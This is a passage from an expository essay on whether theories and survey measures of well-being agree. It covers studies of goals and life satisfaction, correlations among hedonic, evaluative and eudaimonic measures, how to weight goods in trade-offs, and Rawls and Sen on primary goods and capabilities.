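Psychologists have tested a related claim about which goals are good for people. Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, pooled 105 studies with 70,110 participants. All the studies used versions of the Aspiration Index, a questionnaire on which people rate life goals, usually by importance. Its designers work within self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, and divide goals into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Intrinsic goals are personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and physical health. Extrinsic goals are wealth, fame and an attractive image, which depend on other people's rewards or approval. The questions about growth cover autonomy and self-insight, so the intrinsic goals come fairly close to health, relationships and agency.

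People who cared more about intrinsic goals reported higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.27), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also reported slightly less ill-being, such as depression and anxiety (a correlation of −0.11). Bradshaw and colleagues treat a correlation of about 0.2 as typical for psychology. For individual goals, the correlation with well-being was 0.25 for growth, 0.20 for health, and 0.18 for both community and relationships.

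For extrinsic goals, the result depends on how researchers score them. People who rated wealth, fame and image as important reported very slightly higher well-being (0.07) and ill-being (0.07). But some people rate every goal as important, and having goals of any kind seems to be good for people. Some researchers therefore measure how far a person's average extrinsic rating exceeds her average for all seven goals. For example, someone who rates the three extrinsic goals 5, 6 and 7, and the four intrinsic goals 4, 3, 4 and 3, averages 6 for extrinsic goals and 4.57 overall, so her score is 1.43. People with higher scores on this measure reported lower well-being (−0.22) and higher ill-being (0.23).

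Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that this harm applies to people everywhere, whoever they are. The evidence is limited for such a broad conclusion. The well-being figure comes from 14 studies with 2,216 participants in total, and 13 of those studies included North American samples. The ill-being figure comes from seven studies with 966 participants. The finding about intrinsic goals is much more secure, since it comes from 95 studies and more than 62,000 people.

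Even so, the analysis by Bradshaw and colleagues gives only partial support to the claim that the theories converge. People with intrinsic goals did better on a broad mixture of measures that included positive feelings, life satisfaction, self-esteem and a sense of purpose. The analysis tested nine things that might change the size of the correlation, such as age and region, but not the kind of well-being measure. The pooled figure therefore cannot show whether these goals go with pleasure as strongly as they go with purpose. The analysis also counted the satisfaction of basic psychological needs as well-being, and one of those needs is closeness to other people, so someone with good relationships does well partly by definition.

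It is also hard to tell what causes what, since happy people may find it easier to care about their friends. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a study that followed college students for two years. Students with intrinsic goals and students with extrinsic goals were equally likely to achieve them, but only those who achieved intrinsic goals gained in well-being. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, although students may not be typical.

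When people rated how far they had attained their goals, instead of how important the goals were, the correlation with well-being was 0.32 for intrinsic goals and 0.21 for extrinsic ones. So people who think they have achieved wealth, fame or a good image tend to report higher well-being, at least before any adjustment for their other goals. An adviser shouldn't conclude from the meta-analysis that money doesn't benefit people.

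### Where the agreement fails

A correlation of 0.24 leaves room for many exceptions. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people who care more than average about intrinsic goals also report above-average well-being. Some of the other 42 are exceptions only because questionnaires are imprecise, but others may be people for whom the usual causes of well-being don't work. A hedonist or a desire theorist has no reason to find friends for a hermit who wants to be alone and is happy that way, though an objective-list theorist may still think he is missing something. Averages are a sensible guide when advising a stranger, but they should count for much less once she explains that she tried what usually works and was glad to give it up.

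The causes can also fail because of a person's circumstances. In the samples from poorer groups, the correlation between intrinsic goals and well-being was only 0.10, and with just four studies, the true correlation may be zero. This is weak evidence, but money plausibly matters more to people who have very little of it. Bradshaw and colleagues say that a healthy set of goals may include wealth when it brings security.

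What Works Wellbeing's *Why public policy for wellbeing needs more than one approach*, which discusses the philosopher Michael Bishop's work, describes a dying man who has had a good life and says he is satisfied with it. On a life-satisfaction theory he is doing well, but on an objective-list theory that includes health he is doing badly. Bishop thinks that arguing over intuitions about cases like this will never settle what well-being is. The man's family doesn't need to settle it to decide how to help him, because nobody can restore his health, and the theorists would all want him to be comfortable and to see the people he loves.

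Technology can make the theories' recommendations differ. A companion chatbot might make a lonely man feel as warmly understood as a close friend would. A hedonist would want him to have a friend mainly for that feeling, which the chatbot already provides. She could still argue that a friend would drive him to the hospital, or that the chatbot will become dull in a year, but a better chatbot might prove these predictions wrong. An objective-list theorist who values friendship would say that he still has no friend, unless the chatbot can really care about him. A desire theorist would ask whether he wanted someone to care about him or only wanted to stop feeling lonely, and the man may never have had to ask himself that.

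## How closely the measures of well-being agree

The lonely man with a companion chatbot might tell a researcher that he felt happy yesterday but that he has nobody close to him. If few people were like him, a developer could track whichever kind of well-being was easiest to measure and expect the others to rise and fall with it. Researchers have given the same people several well-being questionnaires, and the results allow a rough estimate of how often the measures disagree.

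### Three kinds of measure

Hedonic measures cover a person's feelings, evaluative measures cover her satisfaction with her life, and eudaimonic measures cover how well she functions, for instance whether she has a sense of purpose and is still learning. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends questions to national statistical offices in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025). People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10.

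| Kind of measure | What people rate | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | How much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad | Hedonism |
| Evaluative | How satisfied they are "with life as a whole these days" | Global desire theory |
| Eudaimonic | How far "the things you do in your life are worthwhile" | Objective-list theory, loosely |

The OECD offers a core set of three questions for surveys with little space. Two are the questions about satisfaction and worthwhile activities, and the third, the only one about feelings, is how much pain people have had in the past week. A hedonist would also want to know about pleasure, since someone who is never in pain but never enjoys anything would get a perfect score on that question. Statistical offices can get better data on feelings by having people keep a diary and rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).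 Close to 90% of OECD countries collect data on life satisfaction, but they differ in how they measure feelings and eudaimonia. Official statistics therefore lean towards life satisfaction, which belongs to a global desire theory if Plant is right.

The eudaimonic question fits objective-list theory only loosely because the OECD tells interviewers that respondents decide for themselves what is worthwhile. Marta might give her life a 9 because she thinks looking after plants is well worth doing, but her rating would not change an objective-list theorist's mind about her life.

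### Five measures compared

In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) compared measures they had chosen or designed to match the philosophical theories. They recruited three samples of 504, 303 and 406 people online, most of them from Britain or the United States. Participants rated how often they felt emotions such as "pleased" and "worried", and how much they agreed with statements about their lives, such as "I like how my life is going".

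To measure desire fulfillment, Margolis and colleagues asked people to list the six most important things they wanted in life and rate from 1 to 7 how fully they were fulfilling each one. They used two measures of objective-list well-being. One covers goods that philosophers tend to praise, with statements such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential". The other, which they named the Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale, covers wealth, beauty, sex and social status.

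Answers to questionnaires are partly noise. People misread questions, or answer differently on a bad day, and this makes two measures look less closely related than the things they measure. Researchers describe the noise with a reliability score, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

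corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

In the sample of 504, the hedonic measure had a reliability of 0.93 and the eudaimonic measure had a reliability of 0.77. The square root of the product of these reliabilities is about 0.85, so a corrected correlation of 0.62 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.52. Margolis and colleagues corrected the correlations in each sample and then pooled them, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

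| | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfillment | Eudaimonia | Wealth, beauty, sex and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic well-being | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Life satisfaction | | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Desire fulfillment | | | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Eudaimonia | | | | 0.56 |

Two measures of the same thing would have a corrected correlation close to 1. None of these correlations is that high, but all are high by the standards of psychology. Life satisfaction is the best single proxy for hedonic well-being, desire fulfillment and eudaimonia. Wealth, beauty, sex and status correlate least with the other measures, at 0.50 to 0.58, though even these correlations may be higher than people with high-minded views of the good life would expect.

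Margolis and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with the fulfillment of their desires. The answers had a corrected correlation of 0.93 with life satisfaction, which gives some support to Plant's view of life satisfaction. Desire fulfillment itself correlated with life satisfaction at only 0.77. Some people seem to get much of what they want without being satisfied, and others seem to be satisfied with less.

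### From a correlation to a rate of conflict

A correlation of 0.62 sounds like substantial agreement, but it is hard to tell from the number how often a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would disagree. We can ask a simpler question. If we pick two people at random, how often does one measure rank the first person higher while the other measure ranks the second person higher? If scores on the two measures together follow a bell curve, the probability is

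1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The formula has a simple geometric explanation. Draw the two measures as directions on a sheet of paper, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. The difference between the two people is then an arrow on the same sheet, and it is equally likely to point any way. The measures conflict when the arrow points forward along one direction and backward along the other, and the share of arrows that do so is the angle divided by 180 degrees. For a correlation of 0.62, the angle is about 52 degrees, so the measures conflict in about 29% of pairs.

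Hedonic well-being and life satisfaction, which have a correlation of 0.79, disagree about which of two people ranks higher about 21% of the time. Hedonic well-being and the scale of wealth, beauty, sex and status disagree 33% of the time. Unrelated measures would disagree half the time, so a hedonic measure removes less than half of the uncertainty about which of two people has more eudaimonia.

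Most of these conflicts involve people whose scores are close together. If two people differ by half a standard deviation in hedonic well-being, there is about a 39% chance that the less happy one has more eudaimonia. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If they differ by two standard deviations, the chance is about 13%. The measures are therefore more useful for telling a miserable life from a happy one than for choosing between two fairly good lives, which an adviser often has to do.

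The corrected correlations are better for judging whether kinds of well-being go together, but a developer who has only people's actual answers should use the uncorrected ones. At an observed correlation of 0.52, the hedonic and eudaimonic scores would conflict in about 32% of pairs, in some cases only because of noise.

### One general factor or several

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to dwell on these differences. In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) propose a single general factor of well-being, which they call "h" after "g", the general factor in intelligence research. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why people's answers to many questions rise and fall together. In six samples of 472 to 7,617 people, a one-factor model fitted the answers reasonably well. When researchers instead allowed several factors,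 such as subjective and social well-being, the correlations between the factors ranged from 0.62 to 0.98. By the same formula, two kinds of well-being would conflict in 6% to 29% of pairs.

Margolis and colleagues also found signs of one general factor, which accounted for about 72% of the variation in their five measures. They think it coexists with factors specific to each kind of well-being, which can matter a good deal. For example, open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only 0.01 with satisfaction about one's desires. An education program that made people more open-minded might therefore seem to improve well-being a lot or hardly at all, depending on the questionnaire.

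Disabato and colleagues have evidence against this worry. In the sample of 7,617 people, different kinds of well-being had similar correlations with other outcomes, differing by only 0.07 on average. But models with several factors fitted better in every sample, and the size of the correlations between factors depends on how the researcher builds the model. In the usual model, each question may reflect only one factor, so if a question about self-acceptance really reflects two, the estimated correlation between them is too high. The psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo let every question reflect every factor and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.60 between subjective, psychological and social well-being. At 0.30, the conflict rate is about 40%. But his factors don't match the original definitions of these kinds of well-being, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

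A general factor can also reflect an earlier choice about what to count as well-being. Disabato and colleagues define general well-being as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life", which a desire theorist could accept more easily than an objective-list theorist. They want to separate the causes of well-being from well-being itself. One solution they discuss is to measure only things like life satisfaction and vitality, which don't refer to any particular part of life. This would treat accomplishments as causes of well-being, whereas an objective-list theorist would count them as part of what makes a life good.

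Researchers agree little on which questions to use to measure eudaimonia. Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, counted at least 45 ways of measuring it, which used 63 different elements, including meaning, mindfulness and volunteering. They cite a review of five widely used questionnaires, which found no element common to all five. Depending on the measures, the correlation between hedonic and eudaimonic states has ranged from −0.3 to 0.8, so a researcher could find either that the two tend to conflict or that they mostly go together.

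The choice of scale can affect agreement even within a single project. When Margolis and colleagues replaced their own eudaimonia scale with the widely used Psychological Well-Being Scale, the correlation with hedonic well-being rose from 0.62 to 0.76, and the conflict rate fell from 29% to about 23%. They point out that the Psychological Well-Being Scale includes statements about being pleased with one's life and about daily demands getting one down. Some of the extra agreement probably arises because both measures ask about satisfaction and mood.

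### Why the agreement is probably weaker than it looks

Nearly all of this research relies on self-ratings, and some people give cheerful or flattering answers to everything. Margolis and colleagues measured this tendency with statements such as "I always know why I like things". It correlated at 0.49 with hedonic well-being, 0.48 with eudaimonia and 0.42 with life satisfaction. Holding it constant with the standard formula lowers the correlation between hedonic well-being and eudaimonia from 0.62 to about 0.50 and raises the conflict rate from 29% to 33%. This adjustment may remove some real agreement, since the statements also include "I am very confident of my judgments", and people whose lives go well may have good reason to be confident.

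Self-ratings are a particular problem for objective-list theories. A man may be wrong to think he has realized his creative potential, and whatever causes his mistake may also put him in a good mood. Margolis and colleagues suggest asking people who know him well. His friends' ratings would probably agree less closely with his mood than his own ratings do, although friends have biases too.

Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries. Disabato and colleagues estimate that these rich, educated societies contain about 12% of the world's people, and they limit their claims to these societies. Even in an international study where most of the countries were outside this group, only 18% to 44% of the participants came from those countries. The measures could agree more closely elsewhere, but the theories' agreement would still be untested for most people who might use an AI system.

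Self-rating can make measures of well-being appear to agree more closely than they do, while noise in short questionnaires can make them appear to agree less, so a correction for unreliability is reasonable. But the correction deals only with random error. It leaves in place any habit that shifts a person's answers to all the questions in the same way.

### Raising one measure may not raise the others

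Even if these correlations were measured perfectly, they would not show whether improving one kind of well-being improves another. Taller adults tend to be heavier, but an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. Similarly, happy people may have more purpose because both depend on health or a secure childhood. If so, an app that made people more cheerful would not change their sense of purpose.

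*Longitudinal associations between psychological and social well-being* (Joshanloo, 2024) examines whether these two kinds of well-being change together in the same person. It uses data from 6,453 American adults surveyed up to three times, about ten years apart. Psychological well-being covers things like purpose and self-acceptance, while social well-being covers things like feeling close to one's community. The correlation between people's typical levels of the two was 0.86, but the correlation between their deviations from those levels in a given survey was only 0.55 to 0.61. By the formula above, these correlations correspond to conflict rates of about 17% and 30%, respectively.

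Both of Joshanloo's scales are eudaimonic, so his results don't show how far a person's mood and sense of purpose change together. They also don't show that changing one kind of well-being would change another. If a woman loses her job, she may feel both less capable and less connected to her town, but a course that restored her confidence might do nothing for her ties to her neighbors. The direct test is to help a randomly chosen group of people, then measure several kinds of well-being in that group and in a group that wasn't helped. A developer who finds that an assistant improves users' moods would need such a test before claiming that it improves their lives according to any other theory of well-being.

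### Where the measures split

Measures of well-being differ somewhat in how strongly they correlate with income. In Margolis and colleagues' samples, household income had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction, 0.10 with hedonic well-being and 0.07 with eudaimonia. Its correlation with the Rich and Sexy scale was 0.27, unsurprisingly, since that scale includes wealth. If these correlations reflected the effect of money, a raise would look more than twice as valuable when well-being was measured by life satisfaction as when it was measured by eudaimonia. But all the correlations are small, and with about 1,200 participants, chance could explain part of the differences between them.

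The measures differ more sharply in how they relate to a willingness to manipulate other people. This trait was associated with slightly lower hedonic well-being (−0.13) and eudaimonia (−0.11), but with more wealth, beauty, sex and status (0.20). Margolis and colleagues suggest that manipulation may help people get these goods, or that manipulative people may overrate themselves. An adviser who aimed to raise people's status could therefore encourage behavior associated with lower hedonic well-being and eudaimonia.

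The measures probably disagree about parenthood, which Margolis and colleagues did not include among the characteristics they compared. The parent of a newborn might report being tired and stressed yesterday and still say that the things she does are very worthwhile. She would then score low on hedonic well-being and high on eudaimonic well-being, while her life satisfaction could be high or low. This prediction is based on the survey questions, and research on parents would have to confirm it.

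The largest body of evidence on how the measures behave around the world comes from the Global Flourishing Study, which plans to survey the same people every year for five years. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries. The study's main index averages 12 questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One of the character questions asks people to rate themselves on the statement "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", so the index mixes all three kinds of measure.

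The measures change differently with age. Averaged across the countries, the index rises from about 7.0 out of 10 for adults under 50 to 7.4 for those aged 80 or over. A sense of meaning also tends to rise with age, but physical health gets worse, pain becomes more common, and life satisfaction is lowest in middle age. A hedonist who cared mostly about pain might think old people were doing worse than young ones, while someone who cared about meaning would think they were doing better.

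The measures also give different results for people who faced hardship as children. People who had found it very difficult to get by as children scored 0.27 points lower on the index as adults than people whose families had got by. But in Argentina they reported more meaning in their lives, and in Poland people who had lived comfortably as children reported less meaning. Childhood abuse was associated with a score 0.34 points lower, but also with more volunteering, charitable giving and help for strangers. An objective-list theorist who counts generosity as good for the giver would have to say that the survivors were better off in one respect, though she could still think that the abuse had harmed them overall.

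Countries' rankings also change with the measure. According to a summary by the Templeton Religion Trust (2023), middle-income countries such as Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines often report more meaning and better relationships than many richer ones. VanderWeele and colleagues rank Brazil ninth of the 22 countries and Sweden eighteenth when the index leaves out the two questions on money, but Brazil fifteenth and Sweden thirteenth when it includes them. Many other choices about how to weight goods also affect the ranking.

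Brazilians and Swedes may live equally well but use the scale differently, since people in some countries choose high numbers more readily. The OECD acknowledges this problem but still considers the data meaningful. A habit of choosing high numbers could explain why one country scores higher than another on everything. It is less likely to explain why a country scores higher on meaning but lower on money, because the habit should raise both scores.

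Later surveys from the Global Flourishing Study may show which kinds of well-being change together. In *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues plan to examine how a change in one aspect of a person's life between the first two surveys predicts more than 50 outcomes in the third. They expect to publish a collection of these analyses in January 2027. The surveys include only one question on most aspects of well-being, so noise will hide some real links. People will also have changed for their own reasons, so a developer will still need experiments to learn what an intervention does.

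## Agreement on goods, disagreement on trade-offs

An experiment might show that an AI assistant made its users happier but that they achieved less. Its developer could agree that happiness and achievement are both good for people and still not know whether the assistant had benefited them. To decide, the developer would also need weights, which specify how much of one good makes up for losing some of another.

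Suppose Daniel has two job offers. Waiting tables at a lively restaurant scores 8 for enjoyment and 3 for achievement, and an apprenticeship with a violin maker scores 5 and 7. His sisters Anna and Ruth agree that these are the only goods at stake, and they agree about the scores. If w is the weight on achievement and 1 − w is the weight on enjoyment, then

Restaurant = 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w

Violin maker = 5(1 − w) + 7w = 5 + 2w

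The restaurant scores higher when w is below 3/7, or about 43%. Anna gives achievement a weight of 30%, so she favors the restaurant by 6.5 to 5.6. Ruth gives it 60% and favors the violin maker by 6.2 to 5. They already agree about the jobs, so learning more about the jobs would not settle their disagreement.

A weight also means nothing until people know how much one point on the scale represents. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking whether people value watermelons more than grapes, where the answer depends on whether you count by the piece or by the pound. If Ruth halved every achievement score, she would have to raise her weight on achievement from 60% to 75% to express the same opinion.

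### How far a list gets without weights

The sisters don't need weights when one job is at least as good as the other on every good. This is the dominance rule again, applied to goods instead of theories. Suppose that two options have independent scores on k goods and never tie. One option must be better on the first good, and it has a 1/2 chance of being better on each of the others. The chance that it is better on all k goods, so that the rule can rank the options, is therefore 2^(1 − k).

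Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, designed a survey about hypothetical choices. If a computer had picked the scores at random, half of the choices involving two goods would have been trivial, because one option would have been better on both. They therefore made sure that each option was better on one good. They allowed trivial cases in choices involving three goods, where they make up 25% of choices.

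One option is more likely to lead on every good when goods tend to go together. For a correlation of 0.5, one option's lead on each good can be modeled as the sum of a shared advantage and a separate advantage for that good, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. The option leads on every good if its shared advantage exceeds the largest of its k separate disadvantages, which by symmetry has probability 1/(k + 1). The other option has the same chance, so the probability that either one leads on every good is 2/(k + 1).

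| Number of goods | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 17% |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for choices within one person's life. Even if happy people tend to achieve more, Daniel can't spend the same evening on violins and with friends. With two goods and a correlation of −0.5, one option dominates the other only a third of the time. People also tend to discard dominated options before asking for advice.

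How often Anna and Ruth would disagree depends on how far apart their weights are. Using the same geometry as for the conflict rates between measures, their weights point about 33 degrees apart, so they would disagree about 18% of randomly chosen pairs of jobs. Among pairs in which neither job is better on both goods, they would disagree about 37%. If Anna gave achievement 10% and Ruth gave it 90%, that figure would rise to 86%. Two people can therefore accept the same list of goods and still disagree about most of the choices that involve a trade-off, which are the ones people need advice on.

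### Where weights come from

An adviser could derive weights from her credences in the theories, since achievement has no weight under hedonism and some under an objective list. People who build indices of well-being usually set weights in other ways. Decancq and Lugo (2013), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, review eight approaches, which they class as data-driven, normative or hybrid. With a purely data-driven method, researchers set weights from patterns in the scores, such as two measures that rise and fall together, but these patterns cannot show how much a good matters to anyone. In an earlier version of the survey, Decancq and Lugo say that setting weights involves value judgments about what well-being is, and ask researchers to state their weights clearly enough for the public to scrutinize them.

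Equal weights are not neutral, because no major theory of well-being implies that all goods matter equally. The Global Flourishing Study's main index uses equal weights for its 12 questions. This amounts to an objective list on which each entry counts the same, so the result depends on how the list is divided. With equal weights, Daniel's violin apprenticeship scores higher than the restaurant job, 6 to 5.5. If the list counts enjoyment at work and enjoyment of life as two entries, and each job scores the same on both, the restaurant job scores higher, about 6.3 to 5.7. Readers of an index often find such trade-offs hard to see, according to *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

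The OECD avoids combining scores in its main reports on well-being, partly because any method would be controversial. But readers who want a verdict will probably combine the scores themselves, without saying how. The philosopher Gil Hersch makes a related complaint about accounts of well-being that avoid choosing a theory. He thinks they fail when measures conflict.

Weights set by experts depend on the theory the experts hold. Applying them to a person regardless of what she wants leans towards an objective-list theory, although a panel of hedonists would put all the weight on pleasure. Experts also disagree. In 2011, two groups of prominent researchers gave Britain's statistical office conflicting advice about which well-being questions to ask. One group, which included the economist Angus Deaton, emphasized negative emotions such as pain, stress and worry. When Benjamin, Heffetz and their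 co-authors surveyed the public, the answers gave these emotions only middling weights. Deaton's group may still have been right to include them, because a survey question can be useful if the answers vary a lot, even when the emotion has a modest weight.

Benjamin, Heffetz and their co-authors would rather rely on people's stated preferences than on experts. They asked 4,608 Americans to imagine choosing between two options that would affect the next four years of their lives. In a typical question, one option might be slightly better for health and the other much better for family happiness. A computer randomly picked the size of the differences and the goods, which came from a list of 136 aspects of well-being drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. This let the researchers use a regression to estimate how much each aspect influenced people's choices.

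The overall well-being of oneself and one's family had the largest coefficient, 0.46, meaning that switching which option offered "much higher" well-being shifted the average answer by 46% of the response scale. Health scored 0.42, being a good person who lives by one's values 0.40, a meaningful life 0.32 and life satisfaction 0.31. Not feeling anxious scored 0.13. Power over others, social status and being richer than other people scored near or below zero.

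This method belongs to desire theory, since a good gets weight only if people prefer to have more of it. Which version of desire theory it fits is less clear. People in ordinary life often seem to care a lot about status, so its low scores may reflect what respondents would like to want. Benjamin, Heffetz and their co-authors suggest that such considered preferences may be a better guide to welfare than everyday behavior. A philosopher who counts only informed desires might agree, but one who counts actual desires would think the survey had missed some of them.

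Stated preferences also give weights only for small changes from a person's current life. The estimated change in her well-being is

M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + …

where Δw₁ is the change in the first good and M₁ is its marginal utility, the value to her of a little more of it. If each good matters less as she gets more of it, the formula exaggerates the benefit of large gains and understates the harm of large losses. A predicted loss is therefore a real one, but a predicted gain may turn out to be a loss. For example, a man with one friend might rightly think that a second would be worth a large cut in pay, but he would be foolish to take ten such cuts for ten more friends.

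User-set weights are simpler to collect. Visitors to the OECD's Better Life Index website rate 11 topics, such as income, health and community, from 0 to 5, and the site ranks countries according to those ratings. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analyzes the ratings that about 130,000 users shared. It converts each rating into a share of the user's total, so a user who gives health a 5 and everything else a 4 puts 11.1% of the weight on health, and one who rates everything equally puts 9.1% on each topic.

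These weights also come from people's own preferences, but the OECD chose the topics, so the method combines a desire theory with a list that users didn't choose. One of the topics is life satisfaction, which may already depend on health, jobs and most of the others, so a user could count the same good twice. Benjamin, Heffetz and their co-authors propose testing for overlap by asking people to value an increase in each of two goods separately, and then in both together. If people valued the joint increase at less than the sum of the separate ones, the goods would overlap.

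The website's users never have to give up one good to get another, and they may not realize that raising one rating lowers the relative weight of every other topic. People can call several things important and still value them very differently. Benjamin, Cooper and their co-authors compared ratings of importance with weights inferred from choices. Both methods put the goods in much the same order (a correlation of 0.84), but a rating one standard deviation higher went with a marginal utility about 4.4 times as large. An index that treats a 5 as only a quarter more than a 4 may therefore make people's priorities look more even than they are.

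### How much people's weights differ

In their 2025 survey, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked people to rate many aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100 and then to choose between small changes from those ratings. For example, a woman might choose between raising her health from 58 to 62 and raising her happiness from 70 to 76. If she picks health, she values four points of health more than six of happiness, so a point of health is worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as a point of happiness. The main analysis covers 126 aspects and more than half a million choices by 896 people.

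On average, people valued a point of their children's health about 67 times as much as a point of a typical aspect, and other aspects of family, money and health often 5 to 20 times as much. They valued a point of life satisfaction only about twice as much as a point of a typical aspect. But people varied widely around these averages. Even happiness and life satisfaction, on which respondents agreed more than on most other things, had spreads between about 1.8 and 2.6. A spread of 2 means that about two-thirds of people value a point at between half and twice the typical amount. If the typical person valued a point of achievement and a point of enjoyment equally, and their relative value had a spread of 2, about a third of people would choose Daniel's restaurant and the rest would choose the violin maker.

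An adviser can't learn much about someone's weights from her age or sex. Benjamin, Cooper and their co-authors found that weights differed far more within demographic groups than between them. The OECD's data show a similar pattern. Men gave income only about 0.6 percentage points more weight than women did. In a sample of 27,242 users, sex, age, region and national living conditions together explained just 1% to 2% of the variation in the weight on any topic. Neither study's participants were representative. The first study recruited them from an online marketplace, and the OECD's users chose to visit its website and share their answers.

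Some differences between groups are larger. In the 2012 survey, a sense of purpose ranked 9th among more religious respondents and 72nd among less religious ones. Having many options in life ranked 5th among people over 45 and 35th among younger people. Politics made a bigger difference when respondents imagined voting on a national policy. In that setting, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Across the whole sample, avoiding pain rose from 49th in personal choices to 10th in policy choices.

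People's weights also vary with what they already have, but the direction differs between studies. For many aspects in the 2025 survey, people who had less of a good placed more value on getting more of it. On the OECD's website, users who were more satisfied with their health, housing or education tended to give those topics more weight. One possible explanation is that website users rate how important a topic is in general, while survey respondents judge the value of a few more points. Another is that people often work to get what they care about, whereas illness makes people want health they can't easily get.

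### Choices that do not need exact weights

Many choices are lopsided enough that any sensible weights would give the same answer. Suppose Daniel gets a third offer, which scores 2 for enjoyment and 4 for achievement. The restaurant is six points better on enjoyment and one point worse on achievement, so it is the better choice unless the weight on achievement is above 6/7. A student who plans to go without sleep for a week to finish a hobby project probably faces a similar choice, and an assistant can advise him without knowing exactly how he weighs health against achievement.

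People can also compare options using a range of weights instead of exact ones. Suppose Daniel's family agrees only that a point of any good is worth at most three times as much as a point of any other. To test whether one option beats another throughout this range, they can give each of the first option's advantages a weight of 1 and each of its disadvantages a weight of 3. If it still comes out ahead, it wins on any weights they would allow. With two independent goods whose scores follow a bell curve, this test picks a winner in about 70% of random pairs of options, compared with 50% for dominance. With five goods, it picks a winner in about 40%, compared with 6% for dominance.

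Choosing the range is a judgment, and a narrow range leaves some people out. If the typical person valued two goods equally, and people's valuations of each varied independently with a spread of 2, about a quarter of people would fall outside the three-to-one limit. An adviser who knows the person can use the person's past choices. If Daniel once turned down a promotion that would have given him two points of achievement but taken away one of enjoyment, his weight on achievement is presumably below 1/3, low enough to favor the restaurant. But he may have changed since, or had other reasons for turning it down.

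Some goods may have no exact exchange rate. Suppose Daniel thinks that neither job is better for him, and then the restaurant offers him a free meal every week. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the meal should make the restaurant job better. Yet many people in his position would still be undecided. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz have used cases like this to argue that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". If that is right, no survey could find Daniel's true weight, because he does not have one.

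But Daniel may just be unsure of his weights, and with more thought he might find that the meal does matter. It is hard to tell from the surveys whether someone is unsure of their weights or has no exact ones. Respondents in 2012 could not answer that they were indifferent. Those in 2025 could tick a box to say that a choice made no sense, and could give indifference as the reason. But the statistical model still assumes that each person has an exact rate of exchange, and it treats inconsistent answers as error. A person with no exact rate would probably also answer inconsistently, and the model would still assign her one.

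## Resources, primary goods and capabilities

Daniel may have no exact way to weigh enjoyment against achievement, but he will need money, health and free time whichever job he takes. An adviser could help him get those things and leave the choice of job to him. Political philosophers developed this strategy for governments, which have to serve citizens who disagree about how to live. It seems less demanding for an adviser, because it is easier to know what is useful in almost any life than which life is best.

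### Rawls's primary goods

John Rawls argued in 1971 that a just society should compare its citizens by their shares of what he called primary goods. These are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, such as equal standing as a citizen. He later defined them as the "all-purpose means" that citizens need to pursue their own conceptions of the good.

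Rawls thought a state could distribute primary goods without taking sides between ways of life. A nun and an atheist disagree about prayer, but each needs freedom of conscience and enough money to live on. Both also have an interest in being able to form a plan of life and revise it. The state gives each of them a fair share of primary goods and doesn't ask what she does with it. This neutrality covers only permissible conceptions of the good, so it excludes plans that depend on violating other people's rights.

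On this account, income is good for a citizen because it helps her pursue her ends, whether or not it makes her feel better. *Artificial Persons* (2026) concludes that primary goods could benefit an AI system that feels nothing. A hedonist has to reject that, but she can still support a fair distribution of income because poverty makes people miserable.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people with the same resources can differ greatly in what they can do with them. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) first uses such differences against utilitarians, who want to maximize the total utility in a society. He imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If utility grows with the square root of income and there are 100 units of income to share, total utility is greatest when the disabled man gets 20 and the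 wizard gets 80. The disabled man is then worse off both because he has less money and because he gets less utility from any given amount.

In Amartya Sen's example, a disabled man and a "pleasure wizard" with equal incomes would each have 50 units, but the disabled man would get only half as much utility. An index of primary goods would count the two men as equally well off. Sen also rejected equalizing utility, since that would do nothing for a disabled man who happened to be cheerful. He wanted to compare people by what they could actually do, such as move about, feed themselves adequately and take part in the life of their community.

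In his lecture, Sen argued that an index of primary goods would overlook differences between people in general, because needs vary not only with disability but also with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He therefore rejected treating disability as a rare exception, as a defender of primary goods might.

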